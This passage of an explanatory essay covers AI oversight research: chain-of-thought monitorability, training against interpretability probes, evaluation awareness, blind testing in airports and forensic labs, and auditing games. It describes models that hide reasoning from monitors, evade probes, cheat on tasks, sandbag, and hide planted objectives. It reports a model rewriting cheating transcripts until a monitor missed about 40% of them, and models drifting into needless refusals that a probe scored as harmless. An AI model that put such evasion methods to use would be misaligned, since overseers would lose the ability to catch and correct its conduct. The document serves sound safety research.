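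Suppose that the model mentions such a goal in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected graders scored, and that the graders mark it down in those episodes and nowhere else. The share of all episodes in which the penalty applies is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or about one in 67,000. (Redwood's post prints a figure ten times as high, which would be right for a statement that appears in 1% of the affected episodes.) In a made-up training run of 10 million episodes, the affected graders would score 150,000, and 150 of those would contain the statement.

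Comparing the graders would not reveal this. Redwood supposes that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree about 3% of episodes anyway, so nobody would notice a further 0.1%. The monitorability score would probably miss it too, because it measures whether a monitor can detect hints, solution methods and cheating, and a model could keep writing openly about all of these after it had stopped mentioning a goal.

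Whether so few penalties could change a model depends on how much training there was. The true total is a commercial secret, but Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the graders reacted to the reasoning in 1% of the affected episodes, that would amount to 1.5 billion tokens of training on the chain of thought. If they reacted in 0.1%, it would be 150 million. The reviewer thought the larger amount could exceed what almost any published study of the subject had used.

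OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly address this worry by showing that considerable pressure can leave common features of the reasoning unchanged. The pressure might still change a rare admission, since every penalty pushes against the same few sentences. Redwood asked OpenAI to repeat the experiments with a rare admission of this kind. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough of the reasoning to know that it contained no such admissions.

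Even in the bad scenario, a monitor would probably catch the model when it reasoned towards a harmful action. But the developers would have lost early evidence that something was wrong with its goals. They might also pass the omission on to later models, because companies train new models partly on text written by older ones.

Readers who trust OpenAI more will find this case more convincing. Redwood found it very reasonable if the undisclosed details support it, but not at all convincing to a reader who suspects OpenAI of selecting favourable evidence. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, which is a reason to let outsiders see drafts.

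### Pressure that arrives indirectly

Hiding the reasoning from the grader only partly protects it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes the answers more polite or discreet can change the reasoning too. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work that observed this spillover. Length penalties can also affect the reasoning, since a model trained to be brief may leave out steps that a monitor needs.

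Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that spillover matters more at Anthropic than the accidents do. He guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models, mainly because they don't strictly separate thinking from answering and sometimes think in the answer itself, where training does apply pressure. Anthropic has noticed that Mythos Preview also sometimes thinks in its answers. Guan and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable reasoning of the models they compared, which fits his guess. But it is an old model, and all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting reasoning from their own family.

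Pressure on a model's written reasoning can also affect later models, so a company that grades no reasoning this year could still inherit the effects. Anthropic starts training a new model on transcripts from earlier models, which learned from still earlier ones in the same way. Training gave some of those earlier models some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. For Mythos Preview, filters that could see the chain of thought had also screened some of these transcripts.

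Even using a monitor as intended exerts some pressure toward hidden cheating. When the monitor catches a model cheating, the developers repair the task that allowed it. They don't repair tasks where the cheating was not obvious, so after many rounds of repair, the remaining cheats are the ones the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues acknowledged this in their own work, though they had found no sign of an effect.

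Anthropic tries to limit the problem by separating the monitor from the remedy. When monitoring or an audit finds an issue, staff build a small, fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible remedies, rather than adjusting a remedy until the monitor stops flagging the issue. They then train on a third set of material that resembles neither the original case nor the test.

To measure what repeated adjustment could do, the company took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. None of the rewrites fell below the monitor's threshold for reporting a severe problem when the model had a single attempt, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's explanations between rounds. Training against a monitor would also give a model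 many attempts and a verdict on each. Because the test changed the number of attempts and the feedback together, it doesn't show which mattered more.

So far, ordinary reinforcement learning by itself seems to do little harm to monitorability. Guan and colleagues tracked the monitorability score through the training of OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. On average it rose at first, then held roughly steady, apart from a noticeable dip midway through Codex Max's training. These were only two runs at one company, so the result may not hold for later models or for companies with different methods.

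### Training a model to be easier to monitor

If training can damage the chain of thought, it might also repair it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (October 2026) proposed an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows. This stage uses no monitor and no list of behaviours to look for.

For each prompt *x*, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The method then asks how much more probable an output *o* is after its own reasoning *z* than after the *n* chains of thought for that prompt on average:

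reward = (1 / length of *o*) × [ log P(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log( (1/*n*) Σₖ P(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ) ) ]

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of three others. The average over all four is 0.35, and the term in brackets is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the reasoning had no effect on the output, the output would be equally likely after all four, and the reward would be zero.

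A model could in principle earn this reward with a private code, in which an innocent phrase leads to a particular output. The method discourages this by limiting how much the model's outputs after a given piece of reasoning can differ from the original model's. It also focuses on the least informative chains of thought, so that the model can't raise its score just by improving the ones that were already clear.

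Anwar and colleagues tried the method on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. The method raised the share of cheats the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheats but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the episodes without cheating. Rewarding the model only for writing more brought detection to 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain.

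They also applied the method to a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, after training it to reason more briefly. On a test of hard science questions, the method restored 56% of the lost monitorability, as rated by another AI model, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it restored only 24%.

This method trains on the chain of thought, which the simplest version of the rule inspired by Baker and colleagues forbids. But it avoids the two features that make an ordinary grader dangerous: its reward never depends on whether the reasoning sounds acceptable, and it gives the model no information about what a particular monitor would flag. Nearly two thirds of the small model's cheats still escaped the monitor, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

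The method also might not bring back the rare statements that worried Redwood, because it rewards reasoning for predicting what the model does next. If a model once mentioned a troubling goal that had no effect on its answer, the mention would not help predict that answer, so restoring it would earn no reward.

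## Using interpretability tools in training as well as in auditing

Developers who put an interpretability tool into training take a risk similar to the one they take when they grade a model's written reasoning. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, turns a model's activation *h* into a single score by multiplying each of its numbers by a fixed weight and adding the results to a constant:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

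To choose the weights, researchers collect activations from texts that have some property, such as toxicity, and from texts that lack it. They then fit the weights so that the first group scores higher.

If developers use this score in training instead of leaving it to an auditor, the model loses reward whenever the probe detects toxicity. The score may then fall because the model writes fewer toxic replies, or because it now represents toxicity in a form that the probe's original weights miss. The score looks the same in both cases, so a low score after training is poor evidence that the toxicity has gone.

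The usual answer is to keep some detectors out of training, as testers keep some questions hidden. A held-out detector is less independent the more it shares with the detector used in training. A second probe fitted to different examples may fail along with the first if both rely on the same features of the activations, while a different kind of tool is less likely to.

Developers can also fit a new probe after training, but they need correctly labelled examples. A text classifier can easily supply labels for toxicity, but labels for a hidden motive are much harder to get, because the probe may be the only way to tell which examples involve one.

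### Detecting whether a model recognises a test

Anthropic uses internal activations to check whether its models detect that they are being tested. Test results would be misleading if a model behaved well only during tests, and a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

The company publishes such results in system cards, the documents that accompany its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the tools' readings connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it had made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

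These figures do not show whether recognising the test made the model behave better or worse, and cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of that effect.

Anthropic tried to estimate how much recognising a test affects behaviour in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing its internal representation of being tested. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. The model may therefore help real wrongdoers somewhat more often than the tests suggest. But it may also detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with real users, and the tests may not understate how often it helps wrongdoers.

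Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discusses its analysis of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so the analysis serves as a check on the other tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also covers large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning. The monitoring tool is still held out of training as long as its results do not affect the reward.

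If Anthropic rewarded its models for low readings of test recognition, the 43% figure might fall even if the models still recognised just as many tests. The company would then lose the warning and could no longer estimate how far to discount the other results.

### Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) measured how much training a model against probes damages the probes. Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small open model that had not been through alignment training, and asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or non-toxic. They fitted each probe to activations from 500 replies, averaging the activations over the words of each reply.

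They evaluated three sets of probes: those that had supplied the training signal, two held-out probes fitted to other data before training, and two retrained probes fitted from scratch to the finished model. They measured each probe's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen toxic reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

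In the main experiment, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The researchers used either the text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes to pick the least toxic and most toxic reply to each prompt. They then trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the rejected one.

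| What chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic, so all three versions reduced toxicity. The held-out probes did worst in the first row, where no probe had influenced training. If training on probes ruined them, the held-out probes should have done worst in the second and third rows.

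Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model had to keep its representation of toxicity to tell preferred replies from rejected ones, but the experiment does not test this. A simpler explanation for why the training probes kept working is that they scored the original model's replies before training began, so the model could gain nothing by changing its activations afterwards. This does not explain why those probes did better than probes on the classifier-trained model. The classifier removed slightly more of the toxicity, and the toxic replies that remained may have been subtler.

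The difference may also be noise. Each version had only one training run, and the researchers describe their results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts. If they used the same prompts for the AUC, the classifier-trained model's AUC depends on only about 11 toxic replies, and moving one of them from the top of a probe's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.09.

A second experiment gave the model a direct way to evade the probe. The researchers trained it to imitate 10,000 toxic comments while adding a penalty:

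loss = imitation loss + λ × probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity

Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. Because the gradients were computed through the probe, training could change the model's activations as well as its words. Ordinary imitation raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while training with the penalty raised it to 35%. After training with the penalty, the probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary imitation. A retrained probe reached 0.973.

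These small declines understate the damage to a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered all replies' scores while mostly preserving their order. The AUC depends only on the order, so it would hardly change, but the monitor would miss more toxic replies until somebody lowered its threshold.

Toxicity is also an easy test case because it is visible in the output. The researchers could find every toxic reply without a probe, which let them fit new probes and check whether the old ones still worked. But they could not tell whether the training had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic words.

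### Goodfire's hallucination probes

In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire applied probes to a property that is harder to check. Its paper *Features as Rewards* describes an attempt to reduce false factual claims, or hallucinations, in the larger Gemma-3-12B. Another AI model with web search labelled a set of claims as true or false, and Goodfire trained its probes on those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma wrote a correction or retraction, and further probes scored that response to produce the reward.

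Training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. The same money would have paid for three to five steps with the web-searching model as judge.

The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text that the model in training had written. The probes did not use the activations of the model in training, so that model could increase its reward only by writing different text.

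The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only about 10 of those percentage points came from changes in what the trained model wrote unaided. About 35 came from having corrections in the text, which kept later claims from building on earlier mistakes, and 12.5 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the improvement therefore requires the probes to keep running after training.

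Goodfire also reports that the reward probes, fitted to the original model, work equally well on the trained model's activations. Using the probes to choose among 32 candidate corrections improved the corrections further. This is evidence that a probe can supply a reward and still work as a monitor. But the model's unaided behaviour had changed only modestly, so its activations may not have changed much either. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

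Using a frozen copy also loses some of the information that makes probes attractive. The copy's activations can indicate that a claim looks false, but not why the other model made it. To reward a model for acting from the right motive, a developer would have to read that model's own activations.

### Tests of probes that read the model in training

Libon and colleagues (2026) took that riskier approach in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They trained models against probes that read the models' activations, backpropagating through the probes. Two of the models readily answered harmful requests, and a third, Qwen3-14B, sometimes lied under pressure.

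Frozen probes failed as a training target, because the penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers instead updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer, and the share of honest answers from Qwen rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe. Some of the harmless answers were odd, though. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish", and many other answers were disrupted text.

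New linear probes fitted after training could still detect harmfulness (AUC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (AUC 0.98 to 0.99) about as well as probes on the original models. The study did not establish that a probe set aside before training would have kept working.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested the original probes as well. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, separate two ways in which a probe can influence a model. If *c* is the penalty that the probe assigns to a text, and ∇ stands for the change produced by a small adjustment to the model, then

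∇E[*c*] = E[*c* × ∇log P(text)] + E[∇*c*]

The first term on the right makes penalised texts less likely. The second term lowers the penalty on a text by altering the activations that the probe reads, without changing the text itself. Developers can drop the second term by treating the probe's score as a fixed reward.

In one experiment, a model solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary training, it went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time within ten updates. Penalties based on a probe almost eliminated the cheating, with or without the second term. Another experiment used probes to discourage harmful answers. The two approaches had very different effects on the probe that the researchers had fitted before training:

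| Property detected | Original probe before training | Original probe after training through it | Original probe after use only as a reward | New linear probe after training through the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

Updating the probe during training did not keep the original probe accurate. After 400 updates on one model, the original probe's AUC had fallen to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A new probe still scored at least 0.83.

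Using the probe only as a reward did more to protect the monitor than to protect the quality of the model's answers. With longer training, rewards from a frozen copy of the probe led the model to produce long moralising passages and repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

Fel and colleagues tested the probes on fixed texts, either attempts by the original model or answers from an existing collection. This allowed a fair comparison between stages of training, but it shows only that a trained model still represents cheating or harm when it reads an example. A probe could still miss the trained model's own remaining misconduct, which might look different inside the model.

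Another experiment penalised a model for using a concept rather than for representing it. A model may need to recognise flattery, for example, without preferring answers that flatter. In a model learning to give in to users' objections under this penalty, the original probe's AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new probe detected the property perfectly. Other studies have found that models can learn to evade the detectors they train against, depending on the detector and the training method.

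### The dispute over using these tools in training

In 2025, Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", and the argument over this practice grew in early 2026 when Goodfire described its plans. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. In its illustration, ordinary training on arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech would teach the model both the arithmetic and the pirate speech. Goodfire wants to break the training update into labelled parts and keep only the arithmetic.

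The company accepts that simply deleting the part that produces pirate speech fails, because further training will produce the same speech by another route. It therefore aims not to work against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model to reduce its errors. One way to follow this principle is to run probes on a frozen copy of the model. Critics doubt that developers can label every part of an update correctly, and expect the training pressure to move into the parts that nobody understands.

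Many critics want developers to reserve interpretability for the final test. If training has made a model's answers look good, an auditor can read its chain of thought, and if training has shaped that too, she can examine the activations. Once developers train on the activations, she may have nothing left to check. Some critics also expect that companies will adopt any useful technique until someone proves it harmful. They think companies should instead have to show that an independent detector still works.

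Goodfire acknowledges this tension and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training would use fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders. Audits happen less often, so they could use slower ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire concedes that different tools may rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a change that made one fail might make the others fail too.

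Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that people should research training with interpretability tools before deciding whether to use it on leading models. Some goals are hard to specify through behaviour alone, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than because somebody is watching. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for its activations. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test, because he knows of no lie detector he would trust.

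Nanda worries more about retraining a probe during training, for instance every 100 steps, than about using a frozen one. Developers who train against a frozen probe can probably fit another one afterwards, but if they keep replacing the probe, they may keep pushing the model until no probe of that kind works. He expects retraining to make the method more effective, and therefore more tempting.

The later experiments support his expectation about effectiveness, but their evidence on the danger is mixed. Libon and colleagues updated their probes after every step and could still fit a new linear probe at the end. Fel and colleagues found the feared result in a small artificial network. They repeatedly located an unwanted piece of information and blocked the direction that carried it. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network kept rebuilding the information in a form that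 a linear probe could read. With blocking every ten steps or more often, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network still used the information, and a more complex probe could read it almost perfectly.

Blocking a direction completely is a stronger intervention than adding a penalty, and the network was tiny. In the language models, more complex probes did only slightly better than new linear ones, so there was little sign that the information had taken a hidden form. Fel and colleagues say it is still unclear whether these mostly favourable results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

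The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether long training against one tool also disables other kinds of tools. Nobody in these experiments trained a model against probes and then checked whether an activation oracle or an investigating agent could still find a hidden motive. The disagreement also depends on how much auditors can learn from today's tools. The AuditBench results were mixed, but Anthropic already uses readings of whether a model recognizes that it is being tested to help decide how far to trust its other tests.

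Whether to use a probe in training may depend on the property it detects. If training breaks a toxicity probe, developers can find toxic replies by reading them and then fit a new probe. They may not be able to replace a probe that detects when a model recognizes a test without saying so, because the model's answers may give no sign of that recognition and developers may have no reliable labels. That is a good reason to keep such a probe out of training even if further experiments show that toxicity probes survive it.

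## Tests that the overseers must not recognise

Overseers, like AI models, may behave better when they recognise a test. An airport screener who knows that the next bag contains a fake gun will look harder than usual, so finding it is poor evidence of how she handles other bags. Managers therefore mix unmarked test items into ordinary work. This keeps inspectors alert for things that rarely turn up and lets managers measure how often inspectors miss them.

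Suppose that an inspector recognises a share *r* of the test items and catches a share *k* of those. Of the test items that she takes for real cases, she catches a share *d*. Her score is then

score = *r* × *k* + (1 − *r*) × *d*

Managers want to know *d*, the share of real problems that an overseer catches, and they estimate it from her score, the share of test problems she catches. If *d* is 0.70 and she recognises no tests, her score is also 0.70. If she recognises 30% of the tests and catches all of those, her score rises to 0.79. If somebody gives her a tool that labels every test item, she can score 1 whatever *d* is.

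### Fake weapons in X-ray images

*Threat image projection* software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Real weapons are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report one, and screeners seldom get feedback on their performance. The software shows them threats more often, gives them feedback and records how many fake threats each screener catches. At many airports, European Union rules require a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

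Some of the test images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport with a hit rate of 88%. They estimated that 34% of the airport's test images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, which is an unrealistic place to hide one. These problems affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag or suitcase.

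If screeners recognised all of these images and caught every one, their hit rate on the rest would be (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 82%. The true distortion is probably smaller. The raters had spent an hour learning about the flaws, knew that every image was a test and had no reason to hurry, yet they rated only 14% of the images as artificial in general. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, but warn that screeners might start looking for flaws in the image instead of for weapons, which would harm security as well as the measurement.

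### Undercover testers at checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees screening at American airports, sends undercover staff through checkpoints with guns and imitation bombs. Local staff and headquarters staff run the same tests, so their results can be compared. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US government's audit office, analysed about 15,600 tests from an 18-month period. At checkpoints, screeners consistently caught a smaller share of the threats carried by headquarters testers than of those carried by local testers, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. The detection rates are classified. For checked baggage, the two groups' results stayed within the limit.

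Local testers were probably easier to recognise. One screener told GAO that colleagues often knew about a test because local staff used the same bag every time. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. Recognition may not explain the whole gap, because about 80 local teams assembled their own test items, and some may have made theirs easier to find. Another TSA office takes more precautions, warning the airport's security director only just before it starts, testing several checkpoints at once and leaving after the first round, before word can spread.

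Managers may also help their staff to pass tests. Between August 2003 and May 2004, control-room staff at San Francisco airport tracked undercover testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, then told checkpoint staff what the testers looked like and where they were. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), this distorted the results and could have concealed shortages of staff and training or faulty equipment. The practice stopped after a control-room employee refused to pass on the descriptions, but checkpoint supervisors continued to hear when tests were starting until January 2005.

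### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

Accredited forensic laboratories must test their examiners, but most use declared tests, which the examiners know are tests. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both declared samples and samples disguised as routine cases. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised samples, including false positives and false negatives.

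The Houston Forensic Science Center has run blind tests since 2015. Its quality staff, who work separately from the examiners, invent a suspect and an offence, prepare the evidence and submit it through the police property room. The request for analysis names a real police officer who has agreed to take part. Staff tell the officer about each fake case so that he doesn't give it away if an examiner calls.

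By the end of 2018, the laboratory had submitted 973 blind tests. Examiners had completed 901, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. Among the larger programmes, they recognised tests most often in drugs (31 of 284) and rarely in fingerprint comparison (one of 107). They noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer, a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it, so some of the 51 may have been lucky guesses.

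An examiner who correctly reports a case as a blind test gets a coffee-shop gift card, and one who reports a real case as a test pays a dollar. The reward encourages examiners to look for tests, but an examiner who recognised a test and kept quiet would distort the measurement more, because the laboratory would count her result as blind. Examiners also have to explain what gave the test away, which helps staff make the next one more convincing.

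*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on 51 cases in which examiners judged whether the same gun had fired various bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they called 225 of 558 comparisons inconclusive, even though each had a definite correct answer. They did this for 31% of comparisons between items from the same gun and 74% of those between items from different guns.

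The laboratory counts inconclusive answers as satisfactory, partly because it deliberately submits some poor-quality evidence. Declared tests are less useful for measuring how often examiners give inconclusive answers, because the expected answer is usually a definite match or exclusion.

Finding no false matches also doesn't rule out a low error rate. Only the 143 comparisons between different guns could have produced a false match. After *n* independent tests with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which is about 2% here. The uncertainty is greater than this because many comparisons came from the same case and were not independent.

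Blind tests can also reveal faults in the laboratory's procedures. In one drug case, a supervisor and an examiner both overlooked a ticked box that requested a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added a third check. Sometimes the test itself is faulty. An examiner reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated the sample.

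### Known-answer questions for annotators

Companies that pay people online to label data often mix in *gold questions*, whose answers they already know. A worker's score on these questions is used to estimate how accurate her other answers are. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who provides 400 labels would get 20 gold questions. If she is right 90% of the time, her score on those 20 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

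If the pool of gold questions is small, the same ones keep coming up and workers flag them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that annotators can also collude. Suppose the worker with 400 yes-or-no labels recognises all 20 gold questions. She could answer those carefully, toss a coin for the other 380 and still expect to score 90% on the gold questions, although only about 52% of all her labels would be right.

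One remedy is to generate new gold questions automatically by altering data that people have already labelled. This makes repetition less likely, but people still have to decide which alterations produce questions with reliably known answers.

Gold questions are harder to write when annotators choose the better of two AI answers, because often neither is clearly better. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using pairs for which the preferred answer is highly certain. This makes the scoring fairer, but such pairs are easy, so they may test attention more than judgement, and annotators might learn to recognise them.

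### The 2025 auditing game

In an *auditing game*, one team plants a fault in an AI model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. The game tests whether an audit could catch a real problem. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a specially trained version of Claude.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reported that the researchers trained Claude to seek high scores from reward models (AI models that score answers during training), even when this conflicted with what people wanted. They taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to hide its objective when asked.

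Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

One technique was to have the model write the user's next message. The model had been trained to hide its objective only when writing its own replies, so the messages it wrote as the user sometimes revealed the objective. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features related to the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, the successful teams relied heavily on the training data.

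The result would mean little if the teams had known the objective. Someone who knew about the reward models could have passed the audit by asking for a recipe and noticing the chocolate. A real auditor would first have to work out that recipes were worth checking. Knowing the objective also makes evidence easier to interpret, because a feature related to reward models stands out among thousands of others only to somebody who already suspects that reward models matter.

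The game could keep the objective secret while giving teams the weights and training data, which helped them find the fault. But there were only four teams, whose skills may have differed, and three of them received both kinds of access, so we can't tell how much each kind helped.

People cannot replay the same game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using AI agents instead, because each attempt can begin without knowledge of the earlier ones. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so these rates may be too high. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench allow repeated tests on a wider range of planted behaviours.

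### Auditing games with innocent models

All four teams in the 2025 game investigated a model with a fault, so the game could not measure how often auditors accuse innocent models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of auditors five models. Two were *sandbagging*, or concealing some of their abilities during tests. The other three were innocent, but the researchers had trained two of them to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

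After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and concluded that one of the sandbaggers was the only model fit for release. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct example could restore a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved innocent models too.

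After the game, the researchers tried other methods, now knowing which models were sandbagging, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won, because blind auditors have time to try only a few methods and must also decide which results to trust. During the game, probes had correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger but had also raised false alarms, so the auditors gave them little weight.

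Auditors did better in an easier game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). It used two innocent models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without deliberately hiding it from an audit. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because incriminating conversations got lost among thousands of others. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

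### False alarms, deception and unrealistic tests

A secret test can set off a real emergency response. In 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive on her X-ray machine. According to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*, she pressed a button that should have told her it was a test, but the software failed to respond. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, affecting at least 120 flights, according to the Associated Press' *Security scare disrupts planes* (2006). When the software works, it prevents such alarms by identifying the test after the screener responds, because secrecy is no longer needed.

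Houston takes precautions to keep its fake suspects out of real investigations. It restricts their fingerprints to a local database and checks DNA profiles against an internal list to keep theirs out of the national database.

Secret tests also deceive staff and take up their time. Houston aims for blind tests to equal about 5% of each section's casework. It tells examiners that the programme exists and hides only which cases are tests. Hundl and colleagues argue that examiners benefit too, because they can cite the results in court as evidence of their competence. Supplies are cheap for most types of evidence, although blood samples and related materials cost almost $29,000 in 2018. Such a programme also needs at least two full-time staff.

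A test can differ from a real case even if nobody recognises it as a test. A screener who finds a gun on top of a purse might miss one that somebody has hidden carefully. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using fewer such unrealistic images, and Houston makes its tests more realistic by using drugs and guns that the police were going to destroy.

AI researchers have fewer real examples to copy, because nobody knows what a hidden objective in a future model would look like. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may differ from those that arise naturally. Taylor and colleagues think that sandbagging planted through direct training may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident, but easier to remove with further training. Researchers still plant faults because they can then check what auditors missed, which they cannot do with a model whose real faults are unknown.

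## Hidden test sets and how they lose their value

A hidden test set can lose its value even if nobody recognises its questions. Developers are the first to evaluate their own systems, and they usually test many versions before releasing one. They learn far more from a list of the questions a system got wrong than from a score alone. If they keep every change that raises the score, the system ends up suited to those particular questions, a problem known as *overfitting*. The score then overstates how well the system would do on new questions.

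### Choosing the best of many versions

Luck alone can produce a misleading score. In a made-up example, a company has 27 equally good versions of a chatbot, each of which would answer 50% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. The company tests every version on the same 1,000 hidden questions. The standard error of each score, which measures its typical distance from the truth, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016

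or about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors above the truth, so the winner will score about 53%. The company has not seen a single question, yet its best chatbot looks about three points better than it is. On 1,000 new questions, the same chatbot would probably fall back to about 50%.

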